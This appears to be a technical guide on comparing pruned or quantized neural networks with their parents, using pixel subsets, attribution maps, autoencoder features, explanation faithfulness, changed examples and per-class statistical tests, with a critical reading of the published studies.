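Liebenwein and colleagues used BackSelect to compare pruned networks with their parent. They took 2,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs and seven networks: a ResNet20, five copies of it pruned to increasing sparsity, and a separately trained, unpruned ResNet20. For each network and photograph, they found the most informative 10% of pixels, about 102 of 1,024. They then showed each subset of pixels to all seven networks.

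If $m_i(x)$ is the mask that keeps the pixels network $i$ found informative, and $p_j$ is network $j$'s probability for the true class $y$, the cross-model confidence is

$$C_{ij} = \operatorname{mean}_x \; p_j\bigl(y \mid m_i(x) \odot x\bigr)$$

Liebenwein and colleagues present these values as heatmaps. The table below uses invented numbers to show how to read one:

| Pixels chosen using | Parent's confidence | Copy's confidence | Separate network's confidence |
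| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Copy | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Separate network | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.91 |

The diagonal shows each network's score on its own pixels, which is roughly the best to expect. In the first row, the copy remains confident on the parent's pixels and the separate network does not. The second row shows whether the parent is confident on the copy's pixels. This check is also needed because a copy could respond to everything the parent responds to and also to something new.

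The diagonal stays below 1 because BackSelect chooses pixels that support the class the network predicted, while the table reports confidence in the true class. The original ResNet20 misclassifies 8.6% of test photographs. On those, the chosen pixels support a wrong answer, so a copy that repeats the mistake lowers the score. To test only whether the copy behaves like the original, it would be better to record the copy's confidence in the original's prediction.

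In the experiment, the pruned copies made confident predictions from the parent's informative pixels alone, and the parent did the same from the copies' pixels. Neither was true of the separate network. The copy at 98% sparsity was an exception, because its informative pixels were no longer enough for any other network to make confident predictions. Liebenwein and colleagues found similar patterns with VGG16, with other pruning methods and on artificially corrupted photographs.

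However, the copy pruned to 98% sparsity had also lost accuracy. When individual weights are removed, ResNet20 stays within half a percentage point of the unpruned network's accuracy only up to about 85% sparsity. The copy that most clearly failed the subset test would therefore also have failed an ordinary accuracy test.

Copies with single weights removed were more confident on the parent's pixels than copies with whole filters removed. Differences in accuracy may partly explain this too, since the filter-pruned ResNet20 stays within half a percentage point of its parent's accuracy only up to 45% or 52% sparsity, depending on the method. It would be fairer to compare the two kinds of pruning at equal accuracy than at equal sparsity.

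The separate network is a useful baseline, but isolating the effect of pruning also requires the control described earlier, a parent retrained on the same schedule with all its weights. The computing time is manageable if the engineer tests only one direction. Finding the parent's subsets for 2,000 photographs takes 17 to 33 hours at the speed given above, and the engineer can then test any number of copies on them in minutes.

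### Comparing responses to noise

Liebenwein and colleagues also tested the networks on slightly altered photographs. They added a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each input value, gave the same noisy photograph $x'$ to parent and copy, and measured label loyalty (the share of matching labels) and the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{output distance} = \operatorname{mean}\,\bigl\lVert p_{\text{parent}}(x') - p_{\text{copy}}(x') \bigr\rVert_2$$

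The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two networks' class probabilities. For the earlier example of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.43, 0.47, 0.10), it is $\sqrt{0.07^2 + 0.07^2} \approx 0.10$. Its maximum is $\sqrt{2}$, which occurs when each network is certain of a different class.

They repeated this 100 times on each of 1,000 photographs, for six kinds of network and four pruning methods. The copies generally stayed closer to the parent than a separately trained network did, and the similarity fell as sparsity rose. This supports the subset result with inputs that look much more like real photographs, and it requires far less computation than BackSelect.

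An ordinary comparison already measures label loyalty without noise, so the noise test is useful for showing how quickly loyalty falls as noise increases. High agreement under heavy noise can be misleading, because the labels would match perfectly if noise made both networks answer "frog" to every input. Counting how often each network predicts each class would reveal this.

### What a shared subset establishes

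A photograph with 90% of its pixels masked looks nothing like the training data. In Carter and colleagues' 2020 experiments, a ResNet20 trained only on 5% subsets of pixels classified 92.5% of such subsets correctly but only 21% of whole photographs. So a separate network may fail on the parent's pixels because the two networks respond differently to strange inputs, even if they use similar evidence in normal photographs.

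People also struggle to recognise what the subsets show. Four participants correctly labelled 19.2% of the subsets containing 5% of the pixels, where guessing would give 10%, while the networks scored between 92% and 95%. The networks were slightly more confident on the subsets than on the whole photographs. If parent and copy share a subset, they may both be responding to scattered pixels that people can't recognise as a cat, rather than to a feature such as its ears.

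The choice of pixels may itself reveal the network's answer. Carter and colleagues trained a new ResNet20 on subsets chosen using ResNet18, and it scored 94.9% on such subsets. A ResNet20 trained and tested on whole photographs reaches only 92.5%, while ResNet18 reaches 95.2%. It is hard to see how a network could do better with 5% of each photograph than with all of it unless the selection carried information about ResNet18's answer, though Carter and colleagues take results like this as evidence of real statistical patterns in the photographs. If parent and copy shared a subset, that would still show that they respond alike, but it would be weaker evidence about which parts of the photograph they normally use.

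The subset the search finds isn't unique. For ResNet20, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom edge because of the rule for breaking ties between pixels, and the gradient-based search found different subsets that were also sufficient. The number of pixel positions two subsets share could therefore reflect the tie-breaking rule, which is a good reason to compare confidence instead.

Two networks can both be confident on the same subset of pixels and still behave differently on other inputs. Suppose the parent recognises a cat from either its ears or its tail, and the copy only from its ears. If BackSelect picks the ears, both networks are confident, but only the parent still predicts "cat" on a photograph with the ears hidden. The 2018 method of Carter and colleagues partly addresses this by masking the first subset, searching again among the remaining pixels, and repeating until those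 pixels no longer produce the prediction. Testing the copy on every subset would show that it no longer responds to the tail.

Still, subsets transfer far less well between separately trained networks than between parent and copy. A ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own 5% subsets correctly, but a second ResNet18 trained in the same way classified only 25.8% of them correctly, and a VGG16, which has a different design, 27.5%. The transfer between parent and copy is therefore good evidence that moderate pruning preserves much of the parent's learned response, at least in small image classifiers. It doesn't establish that both networks would respond alike to a new kind of photograph, and accuracy on such photographs can fall at sparsities that look safe on ordinary test data.

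### Comparing attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of an image by its contribution to the prediction. It takes much less computation than BackSelect, usually one forward and one backward pass. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, used Grad-CAM, which weights the outputs of a network's last convolutional layer by how strongly the predicted class depends on them. They pruned a VGG16 to 97% sparsity in 16 rounds, retraining after each, and compared its maps with those of the unpruned parent on photographs of everyday objects.

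The maps had a cosine similarity of 0.790, where 1 means that they have the same pattern. This is less similar than it sounds, because Grad-CAM scores are never negative and even unrelated maps usually have a similarity well above zero. For example, if the parent's scores for four regions are 3, 1, 0 and 0, a map that scores all four regions equally has a similarity of 0.63 to the parent's map.

Park and colleagues also checked how often the highest score fell on the object itself. They counted only photographs that each network had classified correctly:

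| Attribution method | Parent (%) | Pruned copy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 80.2 | 75.4 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 65.5 | 60.2 |
| Relative attributing propagation | 69.5 | 65.3 |

All four methods show a drop of four to five points, so Grad-CAM alone doesn't explain it. But the copy also classified less accurately, with a mean average precision of 87.4% against the parent's 91.8%. Because the two networks were right on different photographs, the columns don't compare exactly the same images. A more careful comparison would use only photographs that both networks classify correctly, and would include maps from an unpruned network retrained for as long as the copy. Training the copy to match the parent's maps raised the similarity to 0.920, so much of the change was avoidable.

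More recent work tests whether pruning makes explanations better or worse, which is a different question from whether they stay the same. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) studies a ResNet-18 pruned by magnitude and then trained further on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Light to moderate pruning made the maps more focused and more faithful, meaning they better reflected what affected the network's output. Heavy pruning made the maps less focused and merged unrelated visual features, even where accuracy did not fall. Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues, in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, study faithfulness in pruned networks that perform several visual tasks at once. A map can be faithful to the pruned copy and still differ completely from the parent's map, so someone who needs the copy to behave like its parent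 has to compare the two maps on the same photograph.

### Comparing internal features

For language models, researchers can also examine the activations, the long list of numbers each layer uses to represent a token. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild these activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Some features correspond to recognisable things, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern.

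In March 2026, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained such autoencoders on three language models with 1 to 2 billion weights and on copies of them pruned without retraining. They counted a parent's feature as surviving if it and some feature of the copy were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Perplexity here is on Wikipedia text:

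| Model, method and sparsity | Parent's perplexity | Copy's perplexity | Features surviving (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 20% | 64.2 | 93.8 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 20% | 64.2 | 286 | 83.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64.2 | 333 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 64.2 | 822 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 17.7 | 53.1 | 71.1 |

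Borobia and colleagues conclude that Wanda preserves features better than magnitude pruning does. On Gemma 3, though, the Wanda copies with more surviving features also had worse perplexity. Half of Llama's features count as surviving in a copy that is useless as a language model, with a perplexity of 2,583. Measuring feature survival is therefore not a substitute for testing the output.

Two autoencoders trained on the same model with different random seeds matched on only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features. Borobia and colleagues treat this as the noise floor, and the share of features that survives light pruning is far above it. But a pruned copy can't be more similar to its parent than the parent is to itself, so this floor may be too low. A more likely explanation for the gap is that they used seed 0 as the reference for comparing parent and copy, so both autoencoders may have started from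 the same random weights and kept some of that resemblance. If so, the proper floor would come from two autoencoders trained with the same seed on different text from the same unpruned model.

This could also affect their most surprising result, that rare features survive better than common ones. In Gemma 3 pruned by magnitude to 30%, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived but only 14.6% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features are easier to damage because they depend on weights shared by many functions. However, training adjusts a feature of this kind of autoencoder mainly when the feature is active, so rare features may match because they stay closer to their shared starting point. Repeating the comparison with different seeds for parent and copy would help separate the two explanations.

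They also removed features one at a time to measure how much the output changed. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the 100 best-preserved and 100 worst-preserved features had almost the same effect, with KL divergences of 0.695 and 0.696. They infer that whether a feature survives pruning doesn't predict its importance. But 0.7 nats is a very large change for one feature out of 9,216. The procedure replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, and if the comparison was with the untouched model, most of the change probably comes from that replacement. Running the reconstruction with no feature removed would show how much.

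Using one existing autoencoder on both models avoids the problem with seeds. For Gemma 3, an autoencoder trained on the parent left 1.1% of the variation in the parent's activations unexplained. At 50% sparsity, it left 2.4% unexplained in the copy pruned with Wanda and 7.7% in the copy pruned by magnitude. An engineer could also record which features are active on each input in both models. But the Wanda copy had a perplexity of 34,020, so the parent's features can still describe a pruned model's activations well when that model no longer works.

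### Comparing written reasons

A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, and users may rely on them. Kim, Kim and Goebel (2026), in *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence*, tested quantized models' explanations on medical questions. In one example, the original model and its quantized copy chose the same treatment for a cancer patient with nerve pain, but the copy's explanation added that the patient's morphine and laxative might have contributed to the pain, a claim the original's explanation didn't support.

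To measure such changes, they had each model explain its answer, removed direct mentions of the answer, and asked the same model to choose again with the explanation in view. A supportive explanation should lead back to the first choice. The table shows averages in percent for four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, quantized to 4 bits:

| Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, copy | Same answer as original | Explanation leads back, original | Explanation leads back, copy |
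| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedExQA | 50.9 | 47.1 | 80.1 | 88.8 | 85.2 |
| MedExpQA | 31.8 | 36.8 | 48.7 | 90.4 | 56.5 |
| ChallengeClinicalQA | 28.1 | 27.0 | 76.6 | 88.2 | 86.2 |

On MedExpQA, accuracy rose by five points while the explanations became much less supportive. But more than half the answers also changed, so this result doesn't show the same answers resting on different evidence. On the other two tests, the explanations' scores fell by only two to four points.

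Kim and colleagues looked at questions on which the compared versions chose the same answer. Using another language model as a judge, they found that the quantized Llama-3's explanations retained about 53% of the original's medical claims on MedExpQA. A version trained to preserve explanations retained 59%. The comparison lacks a baseline in which the original model explains the same answer twice in different words. Its second explanation might also leave out many of the claims in its first.

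The same test, with that extra control, would work on a pruned language model. It would show whether the pruned model gives users the same reasons for an answer as the original does, but not what produced the answer, because a model's written explanation may not describe its computation. To find out what produced the answer, an engineer has to change the input, for example by deleting the symptom that the explanation mentions and checking whether both models change their answer.

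## Finding which examples change

If pruning changes 5% of a network's predictions, the pruned network may be getting rare cases wrong, no longer matching incorrect labels, or giving new answers where the original network scored its top two predictions almost equally. To find out which, researchers have to compare the examples whose predictions changed with those whose predictions didn't.

### Choosing what to inspect

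A simple procedure is to mix a random sample of changed items with unchanged ones and ask reviewers whether each label is right, whether the input is clear and whether the case is unusual. The reviewers shouldn't see the models' predictions, because two different predictions would reveal that the item had changed.

The unchanged items should also have similar margins to the changed ones. Suppose a parent and its copy classify 10,000 photographs:

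| Parent's margin | Photographs | Share that change | Share with a wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.2 | 1,000 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.2 or more | 9,000 | 2% | 5% |

Suppose that, within each row, photographs with right and wrong labels are equally likely to change. The 580 changed photographs then include 89 with wrong labels (15%), and the 9,420 unchanged ones include 561 (6%). Changed photographs are two and a half times as likely to have a wrong label, even though pruning had no special effect on wrongly labelled ones. The same pattern would appear after almost any small disturbance, including rounding the weights, because low-margin predictions change most easily. Comparing photographs with the same margin would remove the pattern.

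### Changed photographs

The best-known inspection is by Hooker and colleagues, who studied PIEs, the images on which pruned and unpruned networks have different majority predictions. They measured how often unpruned networks classify these images correctly. The figures for ImageNet are percentages:

| Sparsity used to find the PIEs | Accuracy on PIEs | Right class among top five, PIEs | Accuracy on other images |
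| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 26.14 | 68.52 | 79.34 |
| 30% | 26.21 | 69.30 | 79.23 |
| 50% | 28.74 | 71.47 | 79.54 |
| 70% | 32.06 | 74.74 | 80.16 |
| 90% | 39.81 | 78.90 | 81.20 |

Accuracy on all images is 76.75%, so PIEs are much harder than average even before pruning. This is partly by definition, because the two groups' majority predictions differ on every PIE, so at most one of them can be right. If the two majorities were equally accurate on PIEs, neither could be right on more than half.

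PIEs found at low sparsity are the hardest. This fits the earlier estimate that about 2,000 PIEs would appear without any pruning. If those 2,000 images are as hard as the PIEs at 30% sparsity, unpruned networks are right on about 49% of the 3,117 extra PIEs at 90%. Heavy pruning therefore seems to reach images that unpruned networks find easier, though still harder than average. (On CIFAR-10, accuracy on PIEs is between 40% and 51%, against 94.89% overall. The corresponding figures for CelebA probably describe the pruned networks, since accuracy on all images falls with sparsity there.)

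Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet images, about half of them PIEs, without telling them which were which:

| Feature | PIEs (%) | Other images (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05 | 8.90 |
| Several objects | 59.15 | 39.53 |
| Fine-grained classes, such as two kinds of crab | 43.55 | 8.9 |
| Blur, overlaid text or other corruption | 13.72 | 14.37 |
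| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract form | 5.76 | 3.43 |

Many PIEs are photographs with more than one reasonable label. If a picture contains a canoe and a paddle but the dataset accepts only "canoe", a pruned network that changes its prediction to "paddle" is marked wrong, even though "paddle" is also reasonable. Corrupted images are no more common among PIEs than among other images, so poor image quality doesn't explain PIEs.

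The largest difference between PIEs and non-PIEs, in fine-grained classes, is also the least certain. Volunteers judged whether three labels were close in meaning. In the paper's sample pictures, these labels are the true class and the most common predictions of the unpruned and pruned networks. If the volunteers saw the same three, the two predictions were identical for every non-PIE, so the question meant something different for the two groups of images. Volunteers could also have recognised an image as a PIE whenever all three labels differed.

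The result for wrong labels also needs care, because the definition of a PIE doesn't use labels. Mislabelling a clear photograph of a cat as "dog" doesn't make it a PIE, since both groups of networks would still predict "cat". But the volunteers' category also includes images with too little information for a person to reach the given label, and networks could easily disagree on those. If 10% of images are PIEs and the volunteers' percentages apply, only about a fifth of the badly labelled images are PIEs, so using PIEs to find wrong labels would miss most of them.

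The study shows that PIEs are harder and more ambiguous than average. It didn't match them with other images of similar margin, so it doesn't show that pruning affects ambiguous images more than another disturbance would.

### Changed texts

Tropeano and colleagues looked for PIEs in four text datasets at five sparsities, which took 9,840 training runs.

For SNLI, one of the datasets, the network predicts whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman painting a mural of a woman's face, and the second says that a woman is painting. Unpruned networks correctly predict an implication, while pruned ones predict a contradiction. In another pair, the first sentence describes seven people in rafting gear going down a river, and the second says that seven men and women are in a yellow boat. The pruned networks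 correctly predict neither, while the unpruned ones are wrong. Both pairs are short and easy to read.

Tropeano and colleagues conclude that PIEs are longer and more complex than other texts, but the differences are small. For BERT on SNLI, averaged over the pruning methods, PIEs score at most 3% above the average on measures of reading difficulty and contain up to 6% more difficult words. They are also up to 2% longer, which is half a word in a 25-word text. Text length would therefore poorly predict which answers change.

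Both pruned and unpruned networks are less accurate on PIEs than on the whole test set, except for a few heavily pruned networks. The accuracy gap between pruned and unpruned networks is also wider on PIEs. This is to be expected, because PIEs are by definition the texts on which the majority prediction of the pruned networks differs from that of the unpruned networks, though Tropeano and colleagues take it to mean that PIEs bear most of the damage.

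In the two datasets of documents labelled by subject, PIEs occurred in every class, not just the rare ones. The number in each class roughly tracked the class's size, except in the most common classes. However, the main comparison used the pruning method with the best overall accuracy, and a harsher method might affect rare classes more.

### Changed chest X-rays

Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, found a much stronger link with rarity. They trained 30 networks to detect 19 chest diseases, plus a class for no finding, and deleted the smallest weights without retraining. Unlike those of Hooker and colleagues, each pruned network came directly from a specific unpruned one, so differences in training can't explain disagreements between the two.

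An X-ray can show several diseases at once, so there is no single top choice to compare. Holste and colleagues averaged the predictions of each group, ranked the 20 classes for every X-ray, and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of class $i$, and $n$ is the number of classes. They called the 5% of X-rays with the lowest correlation PIEs. This fixes the number of PIEs in advance, so their number doesn't measure how much pruning changed the network's behaviour. The correlation also gives every rank equal importance. With four classes, swapping the top two lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, and so does swapping the bottom two, even if the patient clearly has neither of those diseases.

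At 90% sparsity, the five rarest classes appeared 3 to 15 times as often among PIEs as among other X-rays, and X-rays with four or more diseases appeared 3.2 times as often. But these networks were badly damaged, since their average performance had begun to fall significantly at 65% sparsity. The result is therefore weak evidence about pruned networks that still perform as well as the original.

Six radiologists then examined 240 X-rays, half of them PIEs:

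| Radiologists' judgement | PIEs | Other X-rays | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully agree with the label | 55% | 57.5% | 0.35 |
| Image quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.09 |
| Difficulty of diagnosis, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.25 |

In their summary, Holste and colleagues describe PIEs as having noisier labels, lower image quality and harder diagnoses, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in agreement is three X-rays out of 120. The radiologists fully accepted little more than half the labels in either group, so an engineer can't assume that a prediction is right because it matches the dataset's label.

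### Scoring how hard an example is

Inspection by people is slow, so researchers also use scores that a computer can calculate for every training example. One is EL2N, short for "error L2 norm". It measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the label early in training:

$$\text{EL2N}(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert p_n(x) - y \rVert_2$$

In this formula, $p_n(x)$ is the list of probabilities from the $n$th partly trained network, and $y$ is a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Jin and colleagues mostly used ten networks, each trained for 10% of the usual time.

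Suppose the networks give a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for dog. If the label is "cat", the score is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.37$. If the label is "fox", the score is $\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.07$. But the higher score alone doesn't distinguish an unusual fox from a mislabelled ordinary cat.

High-scoring examples can cause large changes to the weights during training, so researchers call them influential, whether their effect is good or bad. Tropeano and colleagues found PIEs concentrated among these examples. With BERT, PIEs made up as much as 80% to 100% of the most influential 5% of some training sets. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning hurts performance on the examples that matter most. A more modest explanation is that examples with high early errors often still have small margins at the end of training, so their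 predictions are easy to change.

A difficulty score from one training run also depends partly on chance. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, repeatedly trained two image classifiers on retinal scans and bird photographs, and measured how quickly each network forgot individual training images. The rank correlation of this measure was only 0.37 to 0.59 between runs of the same classifier, and 0.30 between the two classifiers on the retinal scans. They didn't study pruning or EL2N, but their result is a good reason to average a difficulty score over several networks of the same design.

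### Which training examples pruning affects

Jin and colleagues divided the training examples into 20 equal groups by EL2N and compared the training loss of pruned and unpruned networks on each group. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to its label, so a lower loss means a closer fit.

At the sparsity that gave the best validation accuracy, the pruned networks fitted every group at least as well as the unpruned ones. The improvement was 3.5 to 71 times as large for the hardest fifth of examples, as ranked by EL2N, as for the rest.

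At the highest sparsity that still improved test accuracy, ResNet20 (83% sparsity) and VGG-16 (99%) fitted most groups of CIFAR-10 examples worse than before, especially some of the high-scoring groups. On the other datasets, the fit was still better overall.

Retraining without removing weights improved the fit for almost all groups, while training a narrower network, which has fewer weights from the start, worsened it. The improvement at moderate sparsity therefore comes from extra training, and the decline at higher sparsity comes from having fewer weights. A one-shot copy gets no extra training, so there is no reason to expect the same improvement.

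Test accuracy could rise while the fit got worse because some labels were wrong. Jin and colleagues' experiments with random wrong labels support this explanation. Here are the results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with test errors in percent:

| Wrong labels | Test error, parent | Test error, retrained without removal | Test error, pruned | Loss on wrong labels, parent to pruned | Loss on other labels, parent to pruned |
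| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 17.5 | 16.0 | 12.5 | 0.06 to 3.28 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| 30% | 31.5 | 28.2 | 15.5 | 0.12 to 2.99 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| 60% | 62.7 | 59.5 | 25.3 | 0.27 to 2.55 | 0.14 to 1.17 |

In the first row, the parent network typically gives a wrong label a probability of about 0.94, and the pruned network gives it about 0.04. For the right labels, the typical probability falls from 0.97 to 0.73. Pruning reduces the fit to the wrong labels much more than the fit to the right ones, and performance on new images improves.

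### Rare cases or noise?

These findings have two interpretations. Hooker and colleagues suggest that much of a network's extra capacity goes into unusual examples, so that pruning damages performance on them. Jin and colleagues show that some hard examples are noise that a network does better not to learn. Holste and colleagues leave the question open, mentioning that PIEs could be either given more weight in training or discarded.

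Both sides can appeal to work on memorisation. The memorisation score of a training example is the difference between two probabilities, that a network trained with the example gets it right and that one trained without it does:

$$\text{mem}(x,y) = \Pr[f_{\text{with}}(x)=y] - \Pr[f_{\text{without}}(x)=y]$$

If 95% of networks trained with a photograph classify it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do, its memorisation score is 0.75. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) describes a recent theory that memorisation is necessary for near-best accuracy when the data contain many rare kinds of example. For instance, a network may have only one photograph of a rare bird to learn from. Mislabelled examples also score highly, because a network can reproduce their wrong labels only by memorising them. *APEX* (2026) cites work from 2021 that found both valid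 unusual examples and noisy ones among rare data.

*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, reports that networks forget noisy examples faster than unusual ones, but this isn't a finding about pruning, so it doesn't show that pruning removes noise first. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced wrong labels and pruned networks step by step. Test accuracy first fell, then rose, and finally collapsed. The initial fall occurred with magnitude pruning, gradient-based pruning and even random removal. A moderately pruned network can therefore do worse than its parent when some training labels are wrong, and the benefit may appear only at high sparsity.

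Jin and colleagues tested the value of the affected examples more directly, by changing the training data of unpruned networks:

- Leaving out the 20% of examples whose fit had improved most under pruning raised test error by 0.34 to 0.78 points more than leaving out a random 20%. This held for four of the five networks, so these examples were useful.
- Adding the examples whose fit had worsened most to a small training set gave test errors up to 0.54 points higher than adding random examples. These examples were slightly harmful, at least for the two networks tested on CIFAR-10.
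- Leaving out the images that a pruned VGG-16 misclassified, when 30% of labels were wrong, reduced the unpruned network's test error to 10.1%, compared with about 15% for the pruned network.

The last result is a good reason to treat noise as a problem with the data. If pruning helps because it stops a network from fitting wrong labels, removing those labels and keeping all the weights may help more.

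These tests support the noise explanation for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet, where, with 15% wrong labels, the best pruned ResNet50 fitted the wrong labels slightly better than its parent did. Random wrong labels are also spread evenly over the classes, whereas real mistakes tend to occur between similar ones. And an average over CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes can't show whether a pruned network would stop recognising a disease that appears in one X-ray in a thousand.

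The evidence that pruning harms rare examples more than common ones is strongest in medical images. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested four pruning methods on chest X-rays and skin images. They used average precision, which measures how well a network ranks images with a condition above images without it. Rarer classes generally lost a fifth of their average precision at lower sparsities than common classes did, and by 95% sparsity they had lost more than common classes. This happened whether or not the networks were trained further after pruning. But Khalid and colleagues didn't compare rare and common conditions at equal margins, so rare conditions may suffer mainly because the parent was less sure of them.

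Neither explanation is right for all pruned networks, and the parent's low accuracy on changed examples isn't enough to tell which one applies. An engineer can find out by having experts correct the labels of a sample of changed items, then comparing parent and copy on the corrected labels, separately for rare and common cases. Pruning has lost something valuable if the parent was right about rare cases and the copy is wrong, but not if the copy's supposed errors disappear once the labels are correct.

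### When a large margin isn't enough

Low margins don't explain every change. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of the 1,200 attention heads from GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. They chose heads that weren't needed for predicting Wikipedia text, and perplexity on such text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. But the pruned model could continue only 473 of the 5,540 training passages that the original could continue word for word for 32 tokens.

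On memorised passages, the average margin in log-probability fell from 7.68 to 3.86. On other passages, it fell only from 2.02 to 1.76. The text with the largest margins was therefore affected most, the opposite of what a small, uniform disturbance would do. The drop in the number of passages reproduced exactly is larger than the change per token, because one different token is enough to break an exact match. If every token had the same independent chance of changing, a chance of about 7% would be enough to produce that drop. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro didn't compare memorised passages with equally predictable ones that the model hadn't memorised, so predictable text in general may be affected in the same way.

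A pruned model that changes its answer may not have lost the original one. In an example from *The Benchmark Illusion*, a language model dates the discovery of the Azores to around 1427, while its pruned copy answers "the 15th century". The first token of the original answer still ranks third in the copy's probabilities. Recording the rank and probability of the original answer takes little extra work and distinguishes such cases from those where that answer has fallen far down the list.

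An engineer with time to inspect only a few examples should start with those whose predictions changed even though the unpruned network had a large margin on them. A small disturbance would rarely have changed these predictions, so they are the most likely to show damage specific to pruning.

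## Checking classes and groups of people

Pruning can leave a network's average accuracy almost unchanged while one class or one group of people loses a lot. Suppose a face-recognition network handles 900 people in group A and 100 in group B:

| Group | Parent right | Copy right | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (900 people) | 855 (95%) | 864 (96%) | +1 point |
| B (100 people) | 85 (85%) | 75 (75%) | −10 points |
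| All | 940 (94.0%) | 939 (93.9%) | −0.1 points |

Overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points, but the error rate in group B rises from 15% to 25%. The total number of flips may not reveal the problem either, since 19 flips are enough to produce this table. An engineer has to calculate accuracy separately for each group and then work out which differences are due to chance. The more groups there are, the more will seem to change by chance.

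### Testing a thousand classes at once

Hooker and colleagues tested every ImageNet class with the same sets of 30 networks that they used to find PIEs. For each network, they took its recall on a class (the share of that class's images it gets right) and subtracted its overall accuracy. The subtraction removes any general decline, so what remains is how the class does relative to the rest. Welch's t-test then compares the average difference in the pruned networks, $\bar d_t$, with that in the unpruned ones, $\bar d_0$:

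$$t = \frac{\bar d_t - \bar d_0}{\sqrt{s_t^2/30 + s_0^2/30}}$$

Here $s_t$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations across the networks in each set. If a class's accuracy is 5 points above overall accuracy before pruning and 3 points above it afterwards, and both standard deviations are 3 points, then $t \approx -2.6$ and $p \approx 0.01$. Hooker and colleagues count a class as affected if $p$ is at most 0.05.

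At that threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass even if compression affected none of them. The expected number of false positives is lower when many classes really are affected. At 90% sparsity, 363 classes are not significant. About 95% of unaffected classes should be among them, so there are at most about 382 unaffected classes, and 5% of those is 19. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for each row:

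| Networks | Significant classes | Expected by chance, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned, 16-bit | 58 | 50 |
| 30% sparsity | 68 | 49 |
| 50% sparsity | 170 | 44 |
| 70% sparsity | 372 | 33 |
| 90% sparsity | 637 | 19 |

The result for 16-bit storage is what chance would produce. The count at 30% sparsity is only slightly higher, and because all 1,000 tests use the same networks, the number of false positives can differ more from 50 than it would in independent tests. From 50% sparsity on, the effect is clearly real, with at least 125 classes affected at 50% and at least 340 and 620 at the two higher levels. But up to a quarter of the 170 classes identified at 50% may be false positives, so the list of affected classes is less reliable than the count. Hooker and colleagues mention no correction for multiple tests. The simplest one, Bonferroni's, would require $p$ to be below 0.05/1,000.

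Of CIFAR-10's ten classes, one was significant at 30% sparsity, one at 50%, none at 70% and two at 90%. Ten tests produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time and two or more about 9% of the time, so these counts are weak evidence of any effect.

The test also doesn't quite match Hooker and colleagues' stated hypothesis that the ratio of class recall to overall accuracy stays the same. At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy falls by 4.1 points. A class with a recall of 40% would keep its ratio if it lost 2.1 points, but the test would register a relative gain of 2 points. Some of the 637 classes may therefore have declined exactly in proportion to overall accuracy. This hardly matters at 30% sparsity, because overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points.

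Finally, each class has only 50 test photographs. Averaging over 30 networks gives a precise estimate of recall on those 50, but two photographs that pruned networks reliably get wrong can lower it by 4 points. A statistically significant difference would probably recur in new networks, but it might not recur on new photographs.

### Whether weak classes get weaker

Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, asked whether pruning widens the gaps that already exist between classes. They used datasets with equally many examples of each class, so rarity can't explain the results. Their measure is the gap between a class's recall $R$ and overall accuracy $A$, as a share of accuracy:

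$$B = \frac{R - A}{A}$$

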